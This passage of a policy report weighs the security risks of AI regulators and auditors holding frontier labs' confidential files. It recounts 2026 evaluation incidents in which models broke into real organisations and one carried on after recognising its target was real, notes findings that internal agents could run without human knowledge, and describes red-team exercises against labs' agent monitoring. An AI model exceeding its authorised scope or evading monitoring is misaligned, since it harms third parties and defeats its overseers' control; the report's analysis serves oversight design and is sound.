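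The critics won only limited concessions. Manufacturers still have to report before they have a fix, and ENISA normally still receives everything. A report may even reach more organisations than the manufacturer would have chosen to tell. The exceptions help most with the few reports that would do the most damage if they leaked, if manufacturers recognise those reports within three days.

Reporting began on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on sale as well as new ones. By early December the platform had been taking reports for less than three months, which is too short a time to judge its security because the intruders at the OCC probably went unnoticed for 20 months.

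ENISA may also end up with more information than the Act gives it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the agency run a single entry point for incident reports under several other EU laws, built on the same platform. Companies would like to report an incident once instead of five times, but a single entry point would also give thieves more reasons to attack the platform.

### What carries over to AI

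The four break-ins can't be used to estimate the probability of a theft from an AI regulator, because they are included here only because they were discovered, and there is no matching list of regulators that kept their files safe. If they were the only such break-ins in ten years and 40 regulators held comparable secrets, the rate would be 1% per regulator per year. With only eight such regulators, it would be 5%, the figure assumed in the example of five labs. The true rate would be higher if other break-ins went undetected. The OCC, for example, would have counted as a regulator that had kept its email safe until Microsoft's warning in February 2025.

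Hackers also steal data from regulated firms. In 2014 they took contact details for about 76 million households and 7 million small businesses from JPMorgan, which stopped sending documents to the OCC electronically in 2025. The earlier breach doesn't make the bank's caution unreasonable, but a regulator's worst year should be compared with the records of real firms, which include breaches like this one.

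The cases are more useful as a guide to what thieves might take, because each kind of document has a rough equivalent at an AI regulator.

| Regulator | What is confirmed | What is only possible | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | Intruders accessed supervisors' emails, including information from banks | Exposure of bank customers' data | Emails between a lab and its testers |
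| CISA | Intruders controlled a remote-access device | Access to plants' security plans | Descriptions of how labs guard their weights |
| EMA | Thieves took vaccine documents and published some | Use of the documents by rival manufacturers | Safety cases and officials' comments on them |
| SEC | Hackers took unpublished company results | Theft of results that nobody traded on | Release dates and early test scores |

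None of these thieves is known to have profited by comparing one firm's documents with another's. The traders who used the SEC's files made money from information about one company at a time. The cases are good evidence about the dangers of keeping many secrets in one place and making second copies, but they provide almost no evidence about how much a thief would gain from comparing five labs' research plans.

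These cases suggest that an AI regulator should worry about its email as much as its main document store. Officials could keep safety cases in an encrypted system and still discuss their weakest parts in ordinary email. The OCC had separate systems for receiving banks' documents, but intruders read many of its emails without any known access to those systems.

The firms' reactions may matter most for the American system of AI testing, because it is voluntary. Banks must answer to the OCC whatever they think of its security, and vaccine makers needed the EMA's approval, but a lab that tests its models with CAISI under an agreement is much freer to leave. CIGFO records a similar worry about the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Banks are legally required to file, but the bureau has acknowledged that its database depends on banks trusting it to protect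 the reports, and earlier leaks have put that trust at risk. After a theft from CAISI, a lab could stop providing early access to its models, and officials would have to wait for the public release to test them.

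## What does oversight gain when one body sees every lab?

If a lab left CAISI's programme, officials would lose their early sight of its models and also the chance to compare them with everyone else's. The case for having one body see every lab rests on five benefits:

- An overseer can compare models directly by giving them all the same tests.
- It can notice that a failure one lab puts down to bad luck has also happened at other labs.
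- It can check a lab's claims, for example that its monitoring catches nearly every attack, against results from other labs that use the same method.
- It can warn every lab when one of them discovers a threat.
- It can find the lab with the weakest security and press it to improve.

In the summer of 2026, four labs reported nearly the same accident, so we can ask what a single overseer would have noticed and when.

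### Four labs and one testing company

Irregular, a start-up in Tel Aviv with about 45 employees, tests unreleased models for several rival labs, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. In one exercise, capture the flag, a model must break into a fictional company's network and find hidden information. During some of these exercises in 2026, the test machines could reach the internet, although the models had been told they couldn't. Several models searched for their fictional targets online and broke into real organisations.

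| Lab | When the intrusions happened | When the lab found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Not stated by the lab | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated by the lab | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | May | End of July | 18 September |

Anthropic found the problem first. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Within a day, the reviewers had identified three incidents, involving six runs. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection before the review. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) says that Irregular told all four labs, but it was Anthropic that told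 Irregular, on 27 July.

Irregular confirmed on 18 September that the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all came from the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Irregular had told OpenAI about its case on 29 July, according to OpenAI (2026), which treats that case as separate from the one involving Hugging Face. Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing* reported that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by its independent tester. Google learned about its Gemini model's intrusions at the end of July and decided that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

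Outsiders could not easily have seen the connection at first. After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised clients that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". That was sensible given the public facts, but Irregular had already told OpenAI about another case. On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether the problem had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case was not reported in the news for another six weeks.

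### Would one body have noticed sooner?

If each lab had been required to report an intrusion to one regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, the deadline in the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's report would have arrived by 27 July, OpenAI's by 1 August, and Meta's and Google's by about 3 August. If the reports had named the testing company, Irregular, officials would have known by 1 August that it connected Anthropic and OpenAI. The public could work that out on 4 August, because both labs had named Irregular in their announcements. The regulator would have found the shared supplier only a few days before the public, but would have known about Google more than six weeks before.

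Prompt reporting would have made no difference between April and late July, because nobody had anything to report. Even the two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its logs are full of suspicious activity by design and the models usually strayed late in an exercise, often after hundreds of steps. A summary of test scores sent to a regulator in May would presumably have looked normal.

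A warning from Anthropic within hours might have led AISI to write stricter instructions for a hacking test it started on 25 July, the day after Anthropic identified its three incidents. AISI deliberately gave the agents in that test internet access, and some of them also went out of bounds. But a lab that used its full 72 hours to report would have warned AISI too late. Even a faster warning might not have changed AISI's plans, because it started the test four days after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

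It is also unclear what officials already knew. Google says it notified the authorities, so some government may have heard about Gemini long before September.

The labs might not have considered the cases reportable, either. Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deception against its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the Hugging Face break-in clearly qualifies. The Irregular cases seem even less likely to qualify, because the models had an open connection and didn't have to deceive anyone to use it.

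### Two labs' models on the same test

CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, so there is little recent public evidence about what governments learn by comparing models. AISI's July test is one example. According to OpenAI, AISI told the agents to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a final flag. It named the networks they could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. AISI switched off the classifiers that block hacking requests so it could measure what the models could do without them.

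AISI found 19 events in which agents exceeded the test's scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involved another lab's models. That lab was probably Anthropic, because Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming news site, reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had allegedly used fake accounts imitating real people during AISI's testing. Anthropic replied that the tests did not represent its production models.

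OpenAI reports 17 events for the other lab's models and 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't give the number of runs for each model, so the counts don't show which had the higher rate. If AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol 20 times and the other lab's models 170 times, both would average one event for every ten runs. The counts also don't show how serious each event was. In one of its two events, GPT-5.6 Sol put a server containing attack code on the public internet, although the attack didn't work. The figures also come from OpenAI, whose model had the lower count. An overseer could publish the number of runs and rate each event by severity, and readers would have less reason to suspect it of favouring one lab.

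The test produced a finding that neither lab would have made by testing only its own models. An agent from the other lab had publicly exposed an access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and GPT-5.6 Sol found and used the token. AISI had to run both labs' models to see this, but it didn't need documents from either lab.

### Checking one account against another

Irregular traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", in which a made-up company's name matched a real web address. This fits OpenAI's case, one of Google's and one of Anthropic's. But Anthropic describes two other scenarios as well:

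- Claude Mythos 5 found fictional instructions telling a company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on a real public registry, and 15 real systems ran it.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application.

All of these have the internet connection in common, and Irregular also blames it in its account. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that a shared root cause doesn't make several incidents into one. An overseer with both companies' accounts would see the mismatch immediately and could ask Irregular for a list of every affected scenario.

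Irregular's estimate of how often this happened is harder to check. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's rate of 6 in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, is consistent with that but doesn't confirm it, because Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Irregular is only one of its testing partners. If Irregular ran 20,000 of those runs, the 6 incidents would put Claude's rate in Irregular's tests at about 1 in 3,300. To check the estimate, an overseer would need to know from each lab how many of Irregular's advanced simulations its models went through and how many of those went wrong.

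An overseer would have to read the models' transcripts to settle some claims, because numbers aren't enough. Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president, said that Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions. Anthropic's research model also stopped when it realised its target was real, but it had already broken into the target company's application. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system but carried on. Whether Gemini behaved better than Claude depends on how far each model had gone before it stopped.

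### Passing on a warning

OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's review without any regulator's help. When Anthropic published its results, it encouraged other labs to do the same. A regulator with legal powers could have required every lab to search its records on 21 July. This might have uncovered the other cases sooner, because OpenAI only learned about its own eight days later, from Irregular.

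Government bodies can be slow to share what they know. AISI discovered its agents' behaviour on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. Irregular argues that organisations need a way to coordinate during an incident and should agree in advance how to share sensitive evidence such as transcripts.

After Anthropic's agents submitted the incomplete visa applications, officials immediately told the company to help those affected patch their systems, Clayton said, according to MeriTalk. With contacts at every lab, officials could also have told the other labs to look for the same behaviour in their own agents.

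### Does common oversight improve security?

The best comparison of security rules in other industries is RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). The report covers seven American compliance regimes by its own count, although its table lists eight. The regimes apply to nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

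One reason for such regimes is that a careless firm can endanger the rest. If one electricity company fails, it can black out its neighbours. Labs don't depend on each other this way, but a thief who would settle for any frontier model can target the least protected lab. A lab may also spend less on security if it thinks its rivals are neglecting theirs, and a standard that every lab has to meet would remove some of that pressure.

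The study provides good evidence that inspectors find weaknesses that companies' own declarations miss. The US Defense Department at first let contractors certify that they met its cybersecurity rules. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors that lacked multi-factor authentication and had poor systems for managing known flaws. Health regulators also found widespread failures once they began auditing organisations that had mostly assessed themselves.

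None of this measures how many break-ins the rules prevented. Mitch and colleagues say there was too little public data on the regulated firms' security to conclude firmly which approach works best. They rate compulsory government standards "high" for security, but that rating is their judgement of a possible AI regime, not a measured result. The study therefore can't show whether a regulator would prevent enough break-ins at labs to offset the risk from its own files.

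Oversight can fail when a regulator lacks staff or legal power. The health rules cover more than a million organisations, but the number of investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 and at one point was only 60. An AI regulator would have only a handful of labs to inspect, so it would probably have more trouble finding qualified inspectors than inspecting every lab. The electricity industry's standards were voluntary for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them. A 2005 law then allowed the industry's standards body to penalise violations.

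### How much information each benefit needs

The table ranks the benefits from the least information to the most.

| Benefit | Least information that would be enough | What a thief could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning every lab | An alert of a few sentences | A fault that some labs may not have repaired |
| Spotting a repeated failure | Short incident summaries that name suppliers | Which labs rely on the same supplier |
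| Comparing models | Access to the models, and the overseer's own results | Which unreleased model is the most capable or the easiest to misuse |
| Checking a lab's claims | Numbers of runs, parts of safety cases and some transcripts | How a lab's controls work and where they fail |
| Improving the weakest lab | A full security description and an inspection | How to break into the lab |

The July alert could have read "Check whether test machines that should be offline can reach the internet," without naming Anthropic. Noticing the pattern takes slightly more information, because the reports have to include the supplier. Four reports with only a date and a brief description, which is roughly what the state laws require, might have looked like separate accidents. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would interfere with repairs, the law could require a simple notice first and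 a thorough report afterwards. The notice would be enough to identify a shared supplier if it had a field for the supplier's name.

Only the last two benefits clearly require parts of a lab's confidential file. Even then, an overseer can ask for the evidence behind one disputed claim instead of the whole safety case, and inspectors can read a security description at the lab. They would also learn most of what they need by examining one lab at a time. They could use short reports to decide which lab to visit first, just as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses performance indicators to choose which plants to inspect more closely.

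None of the five benefits requires the overseer to see labs' roadmaps or keep copies of their model weights. The overseer might want a release date to schedule its tests, but it doesn't need to know which research methods a lab has tried and abandoned.

### One mistake about every lab

Irregular's error affected four labs because all four had hired it. AISI's instructions, which did not explain how the agents could use the internet, affected two labs' models in a single test. If one regulator tested every lab's models, a mistake in its tests could affect all of them. For example, models might recognise that they were being tested for dangerous biological knowledge and deliberately answer badly. Every model might then pass, and comparing the scores wouldn't expose the mistake, because they would all understate what the models know.

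Correcting a mistake can also affect all of a tester's customers. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. Irregular says realistic tests sometimes need this access because real attackers use the internet. If its new tests underestimate what models can do, they may do so for every customer.

Compliance rules have similar problems. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years, so every plant in the programme was working from old advice. In the payment card industry, some approved scanning tools failed to detect known flaws, and businesses with serious weaknesses still received certificates.

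### What the public doesn't learn

A regulator that had received all four reports by early August could have kept them secret. Officials would then have known that the cases involved the same supplier, but other companies that hire outside testers would have known only what the labs announced. OpenAI's public report of the Hugging Face break-in gave Anthropic a reason to start its review. If OpenAI had told only the regulator, Anthropic would not have had that reason unless the regulator passed on the warning.

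Secrecy also keeps out people who might explain what happened. Arnold and Llerena note that much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face break-in came from outside government, including from employees of OpenAI's competitors. Some state laws restrict agencies from sharing what they learn about a lab's internal use of its models, which could keep a warning from federal officials as well as the public. METR's president discussed patterns across the industry at a public Senate hearing on 30 September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*), so comparisons between labs don't have to stay inside a regulator.

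Publishing everything would cause other harm. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations that Claude had broken into. But a regulator can disclose that an incident happened without publishing the transcripts. The US health department keeps a public list, known as the "wall of shame", of medical data breaches that affect more than 500 people. An AI regulator could keep a similar list giving the lab, the supplier and the type of failure, and add each case once the lab had repaired the fault.

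## Would several overseers be safer than one?

The evidence behind a public list of incidents has to be kept somewhere, but one regulator doesn't have to hold all of it. Five labs could each send their file to regulators in Washington, London and Brussels, giving all three a full set. A thief would then have three places from which to steal everything. If each lab instead had its own overseer, which saw no other lab's file, a thief would have to break into five places to get all the files.

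### Full sets and divided files

In the earlier example, each of five labs has a 10% chance of a break-in each year and a regulator has a 5% chance. Each file is worth 1. A thief who has all five files gains an extra 5 (*S*) by comparing them. One regulator adds 0.475 a year to the expected loss.

Suppose instead that three regulators each have a full set, and that each has a 5% chance of a break-in. The chance that all three keep thieves out is 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8574, so the chance that at least one full set leaks is 0.1426, or about 14.3%. Putting that figure into the formula in place of the single regulator's 5% gives an added loss of:

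5 × 0.1426 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1426 × (1 − 0.1<sup>5</sup>) ≈ 1.35

This is nearly three times what one regulator adds. To bring the total back down to 0.475, each of the three would have to cut its own risk to about 1.7%.

With divided files, let *r* be the chance of a break-in at each of the five small bodies. Thieves get a particular file with probability 0.1 + 0.9*r*, and they gain *S* only if they get all five. The added loss is:

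5 × *r* × 0.9 + 5 × [(0.1 + 0.9*r*)<sup>5</sup> − 0.1<sup>5</sup>]

When *r* is 5%, the first term is 0.225 and the second is only about 0.0003.

| Arrangement | Chance that thieves get a particular file | Chance that thieves get all five | Loss added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 14.5% | About 1 in 20 | 0.475 |
| Three regulators with full sets | 22.8% | About 1 in 7 | 1.35 |
| Five bodies with one file each | 14.5% | About 1 in 16,000 | 0.225 |

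The small bodies may be easier to rob than one large regulator, because each needs its own security staff. If we ignore the tiny second term, the five together add as much as the single regulator when 4.5*r* = 0.475, so *r* is about 10.6%. Including that term lowers the threshold to about 10.5%. Above it, the divided arrangement adds more than the single regulator, even though thieves would rarely get everything. The Cyentia Institute's estimate for public bodies, 10.9%, would be just above the threshold, although it covers all kinds of incidents, not just espionage.

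The assumption that a thief needs all five files makes dividing them look safer. If any three files were enough to gain all of *S*, the break-even would fall from 10.5% to about 7.5%. The bodies might also share a weak point. If all five used the same software and every break-in came through a flaw in it, thieves would take either all the files or none, and the added loss at 5% would again be 0.475.

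Dividing the files among several overseers also makes oversight less useful. Five overseers who never spoke to each other would not have noticed that four labs' accidents in 2026 involved the same testing company. They could exchange short incident reports, and a thief would learn much less from those than from the files.

### Washington asks to go first

The American and British institutes come closest to each having a full set, at least of test results. OpenAI describes its voluntary agreements with both in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades labs on safety, that both institutes and three private groups had worked on testing its models, including o3. Each of these testers would have had its own record of what it found.

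In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AISI their new models until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

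AISI's clearest loss was Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations. According to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, enikos.gr's Greek account of the Politico report, Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which launched on 22 September. If both companies complied with the request, AISI also missed the chance to test these models before launch. However, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, before release.

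The stated reason concerned American systems, and none of these reports quotes an official claiming that AISI might leak. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, a government would obviously want to use it on its own networks before many other people can. But the request also affected how many copies of the results there would be. Results for an unreleased model are most valuable to a thief before its release, so making AISI wait until then would remove most of the risk from a second set of results, along with most of the reason for giving AISI early access.

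The request did not stop groups outside the government from testing Opus 5.5 before its release, either. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a summary of its own pre-release tests on launch day, according to its list of publications.

The dispute lasted only a few weeks, but AISI can still act as a second check on American testing only while Washington lets it. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing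 Trump Policy* reports.

### Copies from overlapping duties

Even the American scheme for early access involves several agencies. Executive Order 14409 directs the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to design it together, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. The NSA's director must consult at least three other officials before deciding which models cross the threshold. Developers give access to "the Federal Government", and the order doesn't specify which agency. One lab's documents could therefore end up in several offices without any office breaking the rules.

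A lab that has a serious incident may also have to report it in California, New York and Illinois, and possibly in the European Union. The White House accord creates no legal duties, but the Super Intelligence Force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents too, according to The Straits Times.

The danger depends more on what the reports contain than on how many agencies get them. Suppose five agencies each receive a short summary from every lab, and a summary is worth 0.02, a fiftieth of a full file. If each agency has a 5% chance of a break-in, the chance that at least one agency's summaries leak is 22.6%. Giving the agencies these summaries adds only about 0.02 to the expected loss, assuming a thief gains nothing by comparing them, whereas giving a single regulator second copies of the full files adds 0.225.

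The EU AI Office has already asked labs how they guard their weights. If an American agency asked the same questions, each lab would create another copy of its security description, which is probably the document slowest to go out of date. Officials can limit how many organisations receive the most dangerous details while still telling others that a report exists, as they can with the EU's platform for software flaws.

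### When one auditor serves several labs

The companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire external auditors. If each hired a different firm, their files would be largely divided among auditors, but the appointments so far don't seem to follow that pattern.

| Lab | Outside assessors named | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, SecureBio, Accenture | Similar to an employee's for METR, narrower for SecureBio |
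| OpenAI | METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the task |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX | Apparently none by early December | Unknown |

Anthropic describes its appointments in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), where it also says it is in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI named its four firms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Both companies connect these arrangements with the accord. OpenAI says only that they "support" its commitments, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so OpenAI might still hire another auditor.

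METR is on both lists, and it had inside access to more labs before the accord existed. In a trial exercise that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says they also supplied confidential information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they were progressing. Published accounts don't show any government body receiving this much information about several labs' internal use of their own models. METR could then draw a conclusion about the industry, and its *Progress Report March* (2026) says that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge.

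METR staff also know where some labs' defences fail. One spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and another worked with a Redwood Research employee on OpenAI's. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. The labs may have fixed these by now, but a thief who obtained the working notes from both exercises could still learn which kinds of attack each company's monitoring tends to miss.

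In March 2026 attackers found one of METR's machines online and prompted an AI agent on it to reveal a key for using a developer's models, according to MSSP Alert, a security news site. They used the key for three weeks. METR had trouble telling their use from its own because evaluators produce so much traffic. The credits would have cost about $600,000 to buy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. In May, criminals probed METR's public systems and came close to a flaw that could have exposed sensitive data, but they don't appear to have found it.

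After an investigation with its security consultants, METR (2026) concluded that nobody had accessed sensitive information in either incident. The stolen key worked only on public models, and the attackers seem to have wanted money rather than secrets. Still, ordinary criminals got into a machine belonging to one of the few organisations that several labs trust with their secrets.

METR tries to limit what a leak would expose. Its policy has six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's team at Anthropic is separate from the rest of its staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees work there on Anthropic's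 hardware, so METR's servers may hold less than its access suggests. If METR kept each client's records on separate systems too, it would be closer to several small overseers that each hold one client's records.

Boero reports that Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture from evaluators because the evaluators may also work for rivals. An auditor with several clients may therefore learn less about each of them than an auditor with only one client would.

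OpenAI has instead divided its information among assessors by subject. Apollo Research looks for signs that models secretly work against the company, METR examines the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results), Transluce checks whether the company's tests of its models' behaviour are good enough, and Goodfire studies what happens inside the models. A thief who stole from one assessor would get only part of the information OpenAI has shared. But if every lab hired Apollo for the same job, a thief who broke into Apollo could compare all the labs on that subject.

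Limits on access can also protect a company from criticism. Apollo's assessors must tell OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees it hasn't approved in advance, and none of them can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks or to protect its intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Those are sensible reasons to limit copies of sensitive information, but an outsider can't tell whether they explain a particular refusal. Apollo's terms, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, do allow it to list the questions it couldn't assess.

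The remaining four companies have few specialists to choose from. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes only a handful of small evaluators and notes that nobody has settled how to pay for their work. Limiting each auditor to one lab would prevent any private auditor from holding several labs' information, but it might leave some labs with auditors who had never examined a frontier model. Large consulting firms have more staff and probably stronger security departments, but they tend to have many clients.

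### An intelligence agency or a civilian body?

An intelligence agency such as the NSA already has classified networks, secure buildings and staff with security clearances. A civilian body may have to build much of this from scratch, and the break-in at the OCC shows that a civilian regulator can neglect even basic precautions.

Suppose an intelligence agency had a 2% chance of a break-in and a civilian regulator had a 5% chance. The intelligence agency would add 0.19 to the expected loss, compared with 0.475 for the regulator. But a break-in at a lab causes a loss of 20 in this example, because the thief takes everything the lab has, including its model weights. Lowering every lab's breach probability by 0.3 of a percentage point would therefore reduce the expected loss by 5 × 0.003 × 20 = 0.3, slightly more than the 0.285 difference between the two hosts. On these numbers, a civilian regulator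 that was slightly better at persuading labs to fix their security could be the better choice, despite being easier to break into. If the labs had only the files to lose, the regulator would have to lower each lab's breach probability by about six points, from 10% to 4%, to make up the same difference, and the intelligence agency would probably be the safer host.

The 2% may also be too low. Foreign intelligence services already want to get into the NSA, and one that had already broken in would get the labs' files without a second operation. Secure buildings don't stop insiders, either. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents.

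The NSA might also want to use the files. It breaks into foreign computers, so a new hacking technique discovered by a model, or a prompt that defeats a lab's safeguards, could be useful to it. It would then have a reason to delay telling the lab about the problem. The NSA has already kept a flaw in Windows for its own use. After a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting that flaw in 2017, other attackers used the tool in WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak that disrupted British hospitals. There is no public evidence that the NSA has withheld information about a flaw in an AI model from the lab that made it.

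An intelligence agency also tends to publish less. Executive Order 14409 lets officials share the classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't require a public version. A civilian body isn't necessarily more open, as CAISI showed when it halted publication.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out another problem with the NSA's role. The agency's director helps set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and then decides which models cross it. Nobody outside can check the decision, so an error in the tests could go unnoticed. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for a lab to train a model to pass them, but also harder for the lab to show that a test is wrong.

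The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and they don't depend on AI labs for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. The federation accepts that the extra step would take time and money but considers this manageable.

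These centres would be more independent of the labs than of the NSA, which is itself part of the Defense Department. Publishing criteria for trusted partners would give outsiders something to check without exposing any lab's documents. The effect on the risk of theft depends on who keeps the evidence. If the assessor and the NSA both kept a full set, and each had a 5% chance of a break-in, the added loss would rise from 0.475 to about 0.93. If the assessor kept the evidence and sent the NSA only its findings, there would still be one full set to steal, and a second organisation would have checked the NSA's threshold.

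## How can a regulator check labs without keeping their files?

An assessor that sends the NSA only its findings still has the evidence in its own office. A regulator can also hold less evidence by asking for shorter reports, deleting them sooner, reading documents at the lab, or receiving only the answer to an agreed question. Each method gives a thief less to take, but most make some part of the regulator's work harder.

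### What the rules already require

Executive Order 14409 covers the protection of labs' information in a single clause, section 3(b)(ii). Under the Federal Register text, labs would give the government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. The limit on use could matter as much as the security rules, because it might stop the NSA from turning a lab's test results into hacking tools. But the order doesn't define "appropriate" or set a deletion date. It left the details to the voluntary framework, which the government has refused to release, so outsiders can't check what protection the labs were promised.

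The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's emergency services office to limit access to reports about a lab's internal use of its own models to staff with "a specific need to know". Large developers send the office summaries of their risk assessments on internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The need-to-know rule doesn't cover reports of incidents unrelated to internal use, although the state's public records law exempts those from disclosure too. The office and the attorney general may pass incident reports on to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Each recipient then has its own copy, and the law sets no date for deleting any of the copies.

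Two other provisions could reduce the number of copies. A lab that blacks out part of a document it has to publish must keep the full version for five years, so the original stays at the lab. California can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own, so a lab might have to report an incident only once.

From 1 January 2027 the office must also produce an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. Because there are so few large developers, it will need to check that nobody can work out one lab's figures by subtraction.

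*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which predates both rules, recommended that regulators ask only for information they clearly need, have clear policies on how long to keep it, and show it to few staff. It didn't suggest a maximum time. Later work has paid more attention to the overseer's own secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that a test is hard to trust if the tester has no privacy from the lab. Engineers have also built systems that can answer a question about confidential material without giving either party the other's data.

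### Shorter reports and deletion dates

A regulator can hold less information by asking only for facts that could change a decision it has to make, such as whether to warn other labs. It can set a deletion date when each document arrives, then delete every copy on that date, including those in email and backups, and keep only its own conclusion. American federal agencies need an approved schedule before they destroy official records, so they would have to get one approved before the first file came in.

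California's incident form requires only the date, a brief description of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A thief would learn little from such a report, but it would also be of little help to an inspector who suspected that a lab was leaving something out. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, criticizes California's law for having no systematic way to verify that labs keep their commitments. ARI expects enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

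Deleting files helps less the longer a thief stays in the regulator's systems. Suppose each lab files once a year and the regulator keeps the file for 30 days. A thief who copies everything in one quick visit, at a random time of year, has about an 8% chance of finding a particular lab's file. A spy who stays for 122 days, the median for the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, has about a 42% chance, because the file only has to be there at some point during the stay. If the regulator never deleted anything, both would be certain to find it.

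The regulator could also spread the five labs' filing dates evenly through the year. The same spy would then get usually two files and at most three. But the regulator would never have two files at once, so its staff could compare labs only by using their notes, and notes good enough for that would be worth stealing.

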